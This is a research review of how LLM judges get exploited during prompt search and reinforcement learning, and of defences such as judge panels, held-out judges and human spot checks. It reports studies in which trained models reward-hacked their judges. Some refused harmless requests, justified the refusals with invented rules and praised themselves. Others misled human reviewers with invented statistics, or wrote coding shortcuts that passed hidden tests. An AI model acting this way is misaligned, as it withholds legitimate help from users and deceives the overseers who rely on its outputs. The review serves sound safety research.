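*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested this by training a model on school mathematics problems for far longer than it needed. Four small models, including the one in training, each estimated the probability that a solution was correct, and the reward was the average logarithm of these probabilities. This is stricter than averaging the probabilities themselves, because a single very low estimate sharply reduces the reward. Even so, accuracy rose and then collapsed while the reward kept climbing. The model had learned to produce empty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators rated highly. In a version with one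 evaluator, giving the evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the problems prevented most of the collapse.

A panel helps somewhat under lighter optimization pressure. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested best-of-32 selection on 120 mathematics problems with a weak generator. For 37% of the problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct. Selecting by the mean score of five models found a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 10.8% for the minimum score and 7.5% for the best single model. These differences are within the margin of error. The five-model panel did 2.8 percentage points better than the average across the single models, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8.

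Afrin and Shihab also derive a limit on how far selection can inflate a panel's score. If extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, choosing the best of K candidates adds an overestimate of at most

√(2v log K),

where v is the variance of the averaged error. Five judges with r = 0.5 reduce v to 60%, so the limit that applies to one judge at K = 32 applies to the panel at about K = 320. In the earlier example of pairwise selection without mutation, each generation doubles the equivalent K. The panel would therefore delay that limit from the fifth generation to shortly after the eighth, and an infinite number of such judges would delay it to the tenth. Mutation could shorten the delay by producing candidates unlike those used to measure v.

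A low average correlation between judges' errors gives little protection, because a search looks for rare cases. Suppose five judges each misjudge 10% of ordinary candidates, independently, but all of them overrate one phrase that occurs in 1 candidate in 1,000. The correlation of their errors is about 0.01, which makes them equivalent to 4.8 independent judges. Selection will still copy the phrase, because all five judges overrate candidates that contain it.

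### Rotating the judges

Alternatively, a different judge can score each generation. An exploit that only one judge rewards then loses its advantage whenever another judge does the scoring.

For example, suppose ordinary candidates survive half the time under any judge, while an exploit always survives under the first judge but only a quarter of the time under the other four. Relative to ordinary candidates, the exploit doubles in the first judge's generation and halves in each of the others, so a full rotation reduces it to one eighth of its original level. If the program instead assigns each candidate a random judge in every generation, the exploit survives 40% of the time on average, and after five generations it is still at about a third of its original level.

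Drawing one judge at random for each generation is riskier than a fixed order. In this example, there is a 6% chance that the first judge is drawn at least three times in five generations, which is enough for the exploit to spread. In a small population, the exploit can also replace every ordinary candidate during the first judge's turn, leaving the later judges none to choose.

Rotation also conflicts with elitism. If one judge overrates a candidate, that score can keep the candidate in the population for many generations, so the program has to rescore survivors whenever the judge changes. Rescoring brings back the problem that Antipov and Doerr described, in which a good parent loses its place because of one unlucky score. Rotation also doesn't slow the spread of an exploit that every judge accepts.

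### Sending disagreements to people

When the judges disagree, the program can refer the candidate to a person. Kohli's results suggest that this would catch most ordinary errors, but the person would have to review most of the items. The nine judges disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items (68%), which included about 251 of the majority's 280 mistakes (90%).

The remaining 29 mistakes are the kind a search would exploit, because all nine judges gave the same wrong answer. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't reveal such errors. If true quality were lower and every judge overestimated it by that much more, the scores would be the same. *BAITBENCH* (2026) uses two judges to detect cheating by AI agents. In 23 cases, the judges agreed and a person also gave a clear verdict, and the person disagreed with both judges in five of them. The researchers had picked difficult cases, so the usual rate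 is probably lower. Human review therefore has to include some candidates that the judges agree on.

### Cost compared with scoring again

Five judges cost about as much as five scores from one judge, if their prices are similar. Repeated scoring is useful when a judge's scores are noisy, but four more calls add almost nothing if the judge nearly always repeats its verdict, as did two of the judges Norman and colleagues tested. In that case the money is better spent on judges with different faults, though the gains diminish as more are added. In Kohli's data, five judges already provided 90% of the independence of all nine.

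Neither method corrects for luck in the output itself. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) evolved arrangements of small models that write code and scored each arrangement by running its programs once. When the researchers averaged five new runs, the scores fell by 5% to 7%, and the search with the highest score had not produced the best arrangement. They recommend averaging three to five runs per candidate. Likewise, five judges reading a single lucky response will all overrate the evolved prompt that produced it, so some of the budget should go to generating more responses from each prompt.

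A panel of five judges can use fewer calls if one judge scores every candidate and the other four score only the top fifth. This takes 1.8 calls per candidate instead of 5. It would catch exploits that work only on the first judge before the candidates using them reproduce, but it can't recover good candidates that the first judge scored too low.

*Feedback Over Form* uses an evolutionary search, but its evidence concerns repeated runs scored by code. The results on panels come from best-of-n, reinforcement learning or static evaluation, and the case for rotation rests on reasoning alone. Some evolutionary systems do use votes. *MEMENTO* (2026), for example, evolves programs that score an agent's behaviour and selects among them by majority vote over repeated language model judgments, but it does not test whether voting prevents exploits. Wahi treats the value of panels inside prompt search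 as an open question. A direct test would run the same search with one judge, with one judge scoring five times, with five judges together and with five in rotation. Each version would get the same number of judge calls, and people would compare the winners.

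## Judges kept out of the search

A panel of judges that scores candidates is part of the fitness function, so a long enough search can find exploits that work on the whole panel. A held-out judge also scores candidates, but its verdicts never affect which ones survive. The search therefore can't select directly for that judge's mistakes, although it may still find exploits that work on both the panel and the held-out judge.

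### The procedure

1. Choose a held-out judge from a different model family than the judge that guides the search.
2. Before the search starts, have both judges score the initial candidates, because one judge may simply be stricter.
3. Run the search on the first judge's scores alone. Keep the held-out verdicts out of the selection code and the mutation operator's prompt.
4. In each generation, have both judges score the best candidate. The search judge should score it afresh, because the score that made it the best probably includes some luck.
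5. Compare how much each score has changed since the start. If the proxy score keeps rising while the held-out score stalls or falls, the search has probably found an exploit.

The choice of model family matters. Awuni and colleagues found that judges tend to favour text from related models, and related models may share other errors too. Biddulph and Carroll used GPT-5-mini as the judge in their searches and GPT-5 for most of their other measurements. Any error the two models share would have affected both the searches and those measurements.

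The table shows invented scores out of 10 for the best candidate.

| Generation | Search judge | Held-out judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| 15 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| 25 | 8.9 | 5.5 |

The held-out judge's score starts 0.6 points below the proxy score, which is not by itself evidence of exploitation. Over the first ten generations, the held-out score rises 1.6 points and the proxy score rises 2.1, so most of the improvement appears under both judges. Over the next five, the proxy score keeps rising but the held-out score barely rises. After that, the held-out score falls while the proxy score gains another 0.9 points.

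Judges from different model families can agree closely on ordinary answers. *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026), which tests how well AI systems keep track of business projects, used a GPT judge and a Claude judge to score the same answers. The judges ranked five systems in the same order on both types of question that needed a judge, and their scores on individual questions correlated at about 0.9. If two judges agree this well before a search, a gap that opens between their scores during the search is a strong warning that the search is exploiting the judge it uses.

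A small drop may be noise. If repeated held-out scores for one text have a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the fall from 6.3 to 6.0 could easily be chance. Averaging ten scores in each generation reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.2, and adds little computation to a search that already scores a hundred candidates per generation.

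The held-out judge can also be wrong, so someone should check it against labels that weren't used to write its prompt. Wahi tuned one judge's prompt until it matched the reference ratings on 80% of 15 software projects. On the full set of 54 projects, the same prompt matched only 51.9%, though 39 of the 54 reference ratings came from a model.

### Held-out judges and held-out test cases

People who evolve prompts can also hold out test cases, as GEPA users often do. New cases can reveal that a prompt overfits the cases used in the search, and a new judge can reveal that it exploits the original judge.

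| Fault | New cases, same judge | Same outputs, new judge |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt contains memorized answers | Reveals it | Misses it |
| The winning prompt happened to produce good outputs on the selection cases | Reveals it | Misses it |
| The search judge overrates a phrase | Misses it | Reveals it, unless the new judge overrates the phrase too |
| The rubric omits something important | Misses it | Reveals it only if the new judge works without the rubric |

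The frozen cases in Wahi's system belong in the first column, because the judge that guided the search also scored them. When a search evolves a single essay, there are no cases to hold out, so only a new judge can help.

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used both checks on a real evolutionary search. They ran GEPA on the two prompts of an agent that writes reports with citations. Language model judges scored whether each source was relevant and supported the claim, and a wrong answer reduced the whole score to zero. The best prompts raised the score by 0.202 on the 24 tasks used for selection, but by only 0.079 on 500 tasks about other topics. Two more runs also had smaller gains on new topics, 0.130 compared with 0.290 and 0.112 compared with 0.147.

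Memorization seems to explain little of the gap, even though nearly half the text of the winning prompts consisted of training questions with their answers. On those exact questions the prompts gained only 0.090, about the same as on new topics. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to luck in choosing a winner with so few tasks and a noisy judge.

The agent, the optimizer and the judges were all OpenAI models, so the team also had Claude Opus 4.8 score 12 of the new tasks. Its scores showed a gain of 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges on the same tasks. Twelve tasks are too few to show that the gain was larger than the original judges measured. Although the held-out cases showed that the search had produced an inflated score, Claude's scores gave no sign that the prompts had exploited the OpenAI judges.

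Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a more formal remedy for such lucky winners. When the search ends, they freeze a shortlist of candidates. They then repeatedly split a pool of items that the search never used, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to measure how well that weighting performs. The result estimates how well the selection rule will do on new data, rather than reporting one winner's score.

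Held-out cases can also have the same gaps as the cases they came from. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and hid up to ten of the tests for each. Three times, Claude Code wrote a shortcut that passed both the visible and the hidden tests because neither set covered the inputs on which it failed. GPT-5, judging from the problem and the code, caught all the confirmed shortcuts on the clearly specified problems and raised one false alarm. There were only 12 confirmed shortcuts across all the problems, and the agents were not trying to deceive a judge.

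### Weak and strong training judges

The most detailed test of held-out judges comes from reinforcement learning, not evolutionary search. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a training judge marked as met. Three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but their scores did not affect the training.

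Every 25 training steps, the team looked at criteria that the training judge now accepted but had rejected at the previous check. They counted each of these new credits as incorrect if all three held-out judges rejected it. The third column shows how often the training judge agreed with the majority of the held-out judges on answers from the untrained model.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement before training | Incorrect share of new credits |
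|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

These shares probably overstate how much the model learned to exploit the judge. A judge that makes random mistakes will sometimes accept a criterion it rejected before, even if the answer is no better. Once real progress stops, these mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits. The rewards are clearer evidence. Under the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing after the held-out reward levelled off, which random mistakes alone wouldn't cause. Under the strong judge, the two rewards rose together.

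In the medical runs, scores on HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by doctors, differed in a similar way depending on the training judge. With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with the strong judge it rose until about step 350 and then held steady.

The held-out judges weren't fully independent of the training judges, since OpenAI made GPT-5.4 and both training judges. If GPT-5.4 shared a training judge's mistake, the mistake wasn't counted, because the rule required three rejections. The held-out judges may also have rejected some deserved credits in the strong judge's runs, since GPT-OSS-120B matched experts about as well as the three held-out judges did on a separate set of expert-graded answers.

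Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which the training judges gave credit incorrectly. The judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred content that the answer never stated, or accepted something merely related to what the criterion required. These three errors were about equally common. The weak judge gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as the strong one, but the proportions of each error were almost the same. A stronger judge apparently makes the same kinds of mistakes less often, so strength alone may not make a held-out judge independent.

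### When both judges use the same rubric

A held-out judge that uses the same rubric as the search judge can show that the search judge misapplies it, but not that the rubric rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical model trained under the strong judge. The three held-out judges compared its answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% without them.

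Without the rubrics, the judges rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale. They rated it 2.91 points lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 1.02 lower overall. The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. A model trained on such rubrics gains by adding material and loses little when some of it is wrong. HealthBench also gives most of its weight to content that should be present, so a rising HealthBench score doesn't settle which of the two models is better.

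The judges in the comparison without rubrics were instructed to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medicine, but the trained model was likely to fail it, so the instructions probably influenced the result. No human raters compared the two models' answers, so the reversal is better evidence that the two standards conflict than of which one is right.

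This suggests adding a second held-out check to an evolutionary search, in which the judge sees only the request and the candidate. This check could have helped with Targeted Sycophancy, where the judge correctly applied a criterion that rewarded flattery.

### Exploits that transfer between judges

A rising held-out score can mean the candidates are better or the judges share a weakness. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, optimized prompts for answering Swiss law exam questions. Their search resembles a very small evolutionary one because it revises a prompt for six rounds and keeps only the best version each time. They ran it separately with a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, and a strict one, DeepSeek-V3, then had each judge score the prompts optimized for the other. The table shows the gain over the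 original prompt on a 100-point scale.

| Model answering | Optimized for Qwen: Qwen's score | Optimized for Qwen: DeepSeek's score | Optimized for DeepSeek: DeepSeek's score | Optimized for DeepSeek: Qwen's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +5.45 | +7.17 | +3.40 | +2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.20 | +3.50 | +2.79 | +1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +6.51 | +3.92 | +4.72 | +3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | +6.74 | +12.06 | +5.97 | +5.77 |

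Every prompt also scored better with the judge that took no part in its search. For three of the four models, DeepSeek even scored the prompt optimized for Qwen higher than the one optimized for DeepSeek. Elganayni and colleagues suggest that strict feedback produced narrow, case-specific rules, while lenient feedback produced reusable structures. But there was only one strict judge and one lenient judge, so any other difference between Qwen and DeepSeek could explain the result. Nobody with legal training graded the answers from the new prompts, so it is unclear how much of the gain that carried over to the other judge reflects better legal answers.

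The hardest case for held-out judges again comes from reinforcement learning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed Gao and colleagues in using one model's scores as a stand-in for true quality. This gold-standard judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. The team trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores, trained other models to score highly with the smaller judges, and then used the gold-standard judge to score those models' answers to 1,000 new requests.

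Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The team trained some of the reasoning judges to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, and others only to match its scores. Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of consistency between raters, multiplied by 100.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold-standard judge | Gold-standard score late in training |
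|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, matched scores only | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, matched scores only | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

The gold-standard judge worked as a held-out judge should in the first four rows, where its score dropped while the training score approached its maximum. In the last two rows, both scores rose, which anyone following the procedure would take for success.

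The researchers learned otherwise when they read the outputs. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained under the 4B judge, had learned to refuse harmless requests, justify the refusals with invented rules and add text praising its own response. It did this consistently in the 100 or so examples they inspected. The gold-standard judge's prompt already contained warnings against manipulative outputs. The researchers revised the prompt several more times, but the judge still gave these outputs high scores.

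The misleading outputs also earned high scores from a judge that was not used in training. In the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama model scored 89.6% on the creative writing section, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the hard prompts section. Another Llama model, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the two sections, close to OpenAI's o3. Its outputs included made-up requirements, which GPT-4.1 tended to treat as the user's own.

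The gold-standard judge was far from independent in these runs, because it had taught the training judges how to reason about answers. A model that learned to fool the training judges therefore had a good chance of fooling the gold-standard judge too. This risk could not be seen from how often the judges agreed on ordinary answers. The 4B judge that imitated the reasoning agreed with the gold-standard judge slightly less than the 14B judge that gave its scores without reasoning, yet only the exploits learned from the 4B judge also fooled the gold-standard judge.

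GPT-4.1 is better evidence of transfer because it taught none of the judges. But it comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, so its verdicts don't show whether another company's judge would have been fooled. The exploit also took a long time to develop. The gold-standard score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before it jumped, and by then the training judge had scored at least 700,000 answers. By comparison, GEPA's reported searches used at most about 7,100 trial runs per task.

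### When held-out results guide the search

A held-out judge stays independent only while nobody acts on its scores. In the invented table, the candidate from generation 15 has the highest held-out score, and returning it for that reason is a round of selection on the held-out judge. Suppose the candidates from 20 generations are equally good and each held-out score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest score will be about 0.56 points too high on average. Choosing by held-out score also favours anything the held-out judge overrates.

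One such choice does limited damage. The damage grows if the team changes the settings and reruns the search each time the held-out score is disappointing, because the team is then selecting for that score by hand.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured the effect of reusing one evaluation set throughout a search. A language model proposed changes to a program that classifies forest types, and code scored the results, so no judge was involved. In 30 runs of 200 rounds each, with 2,000 evaluation examples, a population search modelled on AlphaEvolve promoted about 429 changes, and 89 of them (20.7%) brought no improvement on separate data.

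Their remedy, REUSE, tells the search only whether it has accepted a candidate, never the score. Later candidates can then depend on the evaluation set only through the history of decisions. If there are K candidates per round and p earlier promotions, the number of possible histories before round t is

C(t − 1, p) × K^p,

where C(t − 1, p) counts the ways to choose the rounds with promotions. REUSE divides its permitted error rate over all these histories and the K candidates that could follow each one. With eight candidates per round and one earlier promotion, round 10 has 72 histories and 576 possible comparisons. An overall error rate of 5% then leaves each comparison a chance of about one in 7.6 million of a false promotion.

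None of REUSE's roughly 96 promotions was false. Its final programs improved by 7.02 percentage points, almost the same as the 7.04 points from taking the best candidate each round, which made 75 false promotions. Most of those false promotions therefore did little lasting harm. REUSE's guarantee also covers only errors caused by chance in the choice of examples. If a biased judge supplied the scores, REUSE would certify that candidates really do score well with that judge.

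Detailed feedback leaks more information about the test set than a single score does. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that, with a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows logarithmically, the test set may have to grow with the square root of the number of submissions. For 1,000 submissions, the logarithm is about 7 and the square root is about 32, ignoring constants. A held-out judge should therefore report as little as possible during a search and should never reveal its written comments.

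In practice, reusing a held-out evaluation often does less damage than theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews work in which researchers built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks. Accuracy was lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets mostly carried over. Those benchmarks had fixed labels, though, whereas a judge has biases that a search can learn to exploit.

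A team that uses held-out scores to decide when to stop can keep another judge in reserve and consult it once, at the end. *JET* (2026) divides its data in this way when it evolves programs that act as judges. One set of examples is used to select parents, another to choose the final winner, and a third only to report results.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop training that needs no held-out judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the model was to write those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the held-out reward's peak, while the training reward peaked at or near the end of the run. The method requires access to the model's word probabilities, and the team tested it only on models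 whose weights were changing, not on evolved prompts.

### When a whole field shares its judges

Even a team that hides its held-out judge may be working with models that other people have already adapted to it. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (2026), makes this argument about information retrieval, the study of search engines and of systems that find documents and write answers from them. She describes a spiral:

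1. Researchers show that a judge agrees with human assessors on the systems of the day.
2. Developers build similar judges into their systems, for example to rank documents or filter training data.
3. The systems improve, and human assessors confirm it.
4. The new systems now share the judge's preferences, so its scores partly measure how closely a system follows the judge.
5. The old validation no longer applies, and worse systems can rise to the top.

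Dietz illustrates the circularity with BM25, a classic method of ranking documents by keywords. If the top 20 results from BM25 defined which documents were relevant, BM25 would get a perfect score even if its results were bad.

She argues that safeguards on the judge's side lose their effect over time because developers can build them into their own systems. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* (2026), a plain-language version of the argument, extends this to judges from other model families, which still share much of their training text. The mutation operator in an evolutionary search could have learned the same preferences as the judge during training, and so introduce them before the search has selected anything.

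The paper is a short position piece and doesn't measure how far systems have drifted. Its third step also weakens the most pessimistic reading, since optimizing for a judge often produces results that people prefer. The danger is that nobody notices when this stops being true. Dietz therefore wants researchers to revalidate judges in every evaluation cycle against fresh human judgments of current systems. She considers human judgment harder to build into a system than a language model judge. Developers can still train reward models on old human ratings, however, so the judgments have to be new.

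## Human spot checks

Dietz wants fresh human judgments of current systems, and the same reasoning applies within a single search. By generation 25, the candidates may look nothing like the outputs used to validate the judge. People can check the candidates by reading a sample, but how much they learn depends on which ones they read, how many, and whether they have the time and sources to notice a fault.

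### Agreement on close contests

Most validations test a judge on systems of very different quality, which are easy to rank. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) compared popular judges with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. They used Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Length-controlled AlpacaEval had a tau of 0.87 over the whole leaderboard, which means it ordered about 93% of pairs as people did. Among models less than 2 AlpacaEval points apart, a typical size for a published improvement, tau was 0.20, or about 60% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Arena-Hard fell from 0.77 to 0.21 under the same limit, and MT-Bench fell from 0.79 to 0.35 for models within half a point.

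Human votes also separate close models less reliably, which explains some of this drop. The leaderboard dates from May 2024, and newer judges may do better. But nearly all contests late in a search are close, so high overall agreement is weak evidence of agreement on those contests.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a similar gap with best-of-n selection. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and its scores correlated at 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores. Most of that correlation came from differences between prompts, since some prompts got poor responses from every model. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Choosing the response with the highest GPT-5 score gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect choice would have given.

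Part of the problem was that two thirds of the pairs tied, because the judge used only about 20 values on its 0 to 100 scale. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking the judge to pick the better response raised the captured share from 21% to 61%, although some deliberately easy pairs inflated both figures. Anyone validating a judge for a search should therefore measure its agreement with people on candidates that compete for the same place.

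### Which outputs to read

Reviewers should read the top-scoring outputs and the late generations, where selection concentrates exploits. They should also read outputs on which the search judge and a held-out judge disagree, and some on which all the judges agree, because judges can be unanimously wrong, as Kohli's sometimes were. A few rejected candidates are worth reading too, in case the judge is eliminating good work.

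A sample chosen this way is good for finding exploits but misleading about how common they are. Suppose the judges disagree on 10% of outputs, and reviewers find exploits in 30% of the disputed outputs and 2% of the others. If they read equal numbers of each, 16% of the outputs they read will contain an exploit. The rate across all outputs is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%. Reviewers can calculate this rate only if they sample at random within each group and know how large the groups are.

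### A blind comparison of early and late winners

Finding an exploit doesn't show whether the search has also made the work better. For that, people can compare the best early candidate with the best late one:

1. Run the early and late prompts on the same new tasks. If the search evolves texts instead, collect the early and late winners from searches on many different requests.
2. Keep the pairs whose lengths differ by less than, say, 10%.
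3. Put each pair in random order and hide the scores and generation numbers.
4. Ask reviewers which output is better, and separately whether either contains a serious fault.
5. Have the search judge compare the same pairs.

Suppose the judge picks the late output in 85 of 100 pairs and people pick it in 52. The judge's choices indicate a large improvement that people's choices don't confirm, and length can't explain the difference.

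Matching for length matters because length and quality are often hard to separate. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared outputs that the researchers had generated at different levels of quality. The better output was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. Annotators picked the better output 66.9% of the time, but they could have been responding to either quality or length. The researchers then regenerated outputs so that the worse one was longer, but they warn that this may also have changed the quality. It is safer to select pairs that already have similar lengths than to rewrite them. If the late outputs are nearly all longer, few pairs will match, and reviewers should also compare some unmatched pairs because the extra length may be useful.

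Human reviewers answer a separate question about faults because a preference can hide them. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical answers, found that the winning answers in pairwise comparisons were longer and that preference was negatively associated with scores on safety-critical criteria.

### How many outputs to read

If a share p of all outputs contains an exploit, the chance that n random outputs contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

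upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If reviewers find no exploits in 60 sampled outputs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the exploit rate is 4.9%. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 clean outputs. One exploit among 60 raises the limit to about 8%. These limits apply only to the population that reviewers sampled, not to the outputs of another run.

Win rates are also less certain than they look. The margin of error is about

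±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

which is 9.8 percentage points for a win rate near 50% and 100 comparisons. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a refinement called the Wilson interval for small samples. With 60 wins in 100, it runs from 50.2% to 69.1%, so the result only just rules out an even split. If people really prefer the late winner 60% of the time, 100 comparisons will show a clear preference in only about half of all attempts. About 200 comparisons would show it four times in five. A margin of 5 points takes about 385.

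### Combining judge scores with human labels

Prediction-powered inference gets more out of a small number of human labels. The method, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses the labels to measure the judge's average error and then subtracts that error from the judge's average score:

estimate = average judge score on N unlabelled outputs − average of (judge score − human score) on n labelled outputs.

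The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of (judge − human) / n + variance of judge scores / N).

Suppose the judge gives 1,000 outputs from the last generation an average of 7.9 out of 10, and people score another 50 drawn at random from the same generation. On those 50, the judge's average is 8.0 and the human average is 6.8, so the judge scores 1.2 points too high on average. The estimated human average for the generation is therefore 7.9 − 1.2 = 6.7. If the standard deviation is 1.0 for the judge's errors and 1.2 for its scores, the 95% margin of error is ±0.29. The 50 human scores alone, with a standard deviation of 1.5, would give 6.8 ± 0.42.

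The labels must come from the outputs under assessment, because the judge's error changes as the search proceeds. If the judge scored outputs only 0.3 points too high in the first generation, labels from that generation would give a corrected score of 7.6 for the last generation instead of 6.7, and the check would miss the inflation it is meant to measure. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that labelled and unlabelled items come from the same distribution, though they also extend the method to some kinds of distribution shift.

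Arawjo also warns against using the same labels to tune the judge, even by reading the disagreements and adjusting its prompt. The judge would then fit those items unusually well, and the correction would be too small. He recommends at least 30 labels for each version compared and sets 15 as the minimum.

Judge scores need correction even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because a small bias in a precise judge produces clear, consistent false differences, which random errors would hide in a noisier judge. Arawjo illustrates this with synthetic scores for a writing tool that has a new plain-style setting. The setting improved quality by 1.5 points out of 25, but it also made the texts shorter,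 and the judge rewarded length. The judge's scores therefore showed a difference of −0.08 points, even though its agreement with people was 0.83. After correction with 15 human labels for each version, the difference was 1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between judge and human scores. By Arawjo's formula, n labels out of N scored outputs are worth about

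n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

labels without the judge. In the example with 50 labels, ρ² is about 0.56, so they are worth about 107. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and finds little benefit below 0.2. Landesberg's correlation of 0.27 among responses to the same prompt gives a ρ² of 0.07. If correlations in a late generation are similar, the correction remains valid, but the judge's scores add almost nothing to the human labels.

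The method also estimates an average, so it can miss a rare exploit. If 1% of outputs contain an exploit, a sample of 50 labelled outputs has a 61% chance of containing none. The method corrects the judge towards the human labels, including any consistent mistakes in them.

### What reviewers miss

People share several of the judges' preferences. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found that people judging relevance in Hindi chose the longer answer 85.6% of the time. Across the test, GPT-4o mini's preference for length was 11.3 percentage points stronger than people's, while Qwen2.5-7B's was 1.9 points weaker. Human labels can therefore show when a judge favors longer answers more than people do, but they can't reveal a preference for length that both share.

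Flattery also works on people, to a limited extent. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), Naveed and Fain gave each of about 400 people one of four versions of an assistant for discussing policy or improving an email. People found the version instructed to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the others. On a separate test in which a simulated user pushed for wrong answers, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the most sycophantic version.

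Participants in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), however, noticed when flattery was stronger, and in most conditions they found the most flattering responses less warm than milder ones. Reviewers also have less reason to enjoy flattery aimed at someone else. Telling them to watch for it may not be enough. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels warning of sycophancy changed how people saw a chatbot but did not reduce its effect on them.

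Reviewers also disagree with one another. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), research assistants agreed 72.9% of the time on whether a chatbot had raised a particular consideration, which the paper notes is about the rate expected of two people who are each right 84% of the time. So a judge that disagrees with one reviewer is not necessarily wrong. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) recommends comparing the judge with a person whose ratings were left out of the reference, separately for items people agree on and items they dispute. On three software engineering benchmarks, the best judges from the original studies scored below that person overall.

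The most worrying evidence comes from reinforcement learning. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards meant to imitate human approval. People then judged whether the models' answers were correct, with three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten for a program. They earned more for judging correctly. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers.

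| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes harder to spot. Their arguments used invented statistics and selective quotations more convincingly. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the reviewers wrote. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

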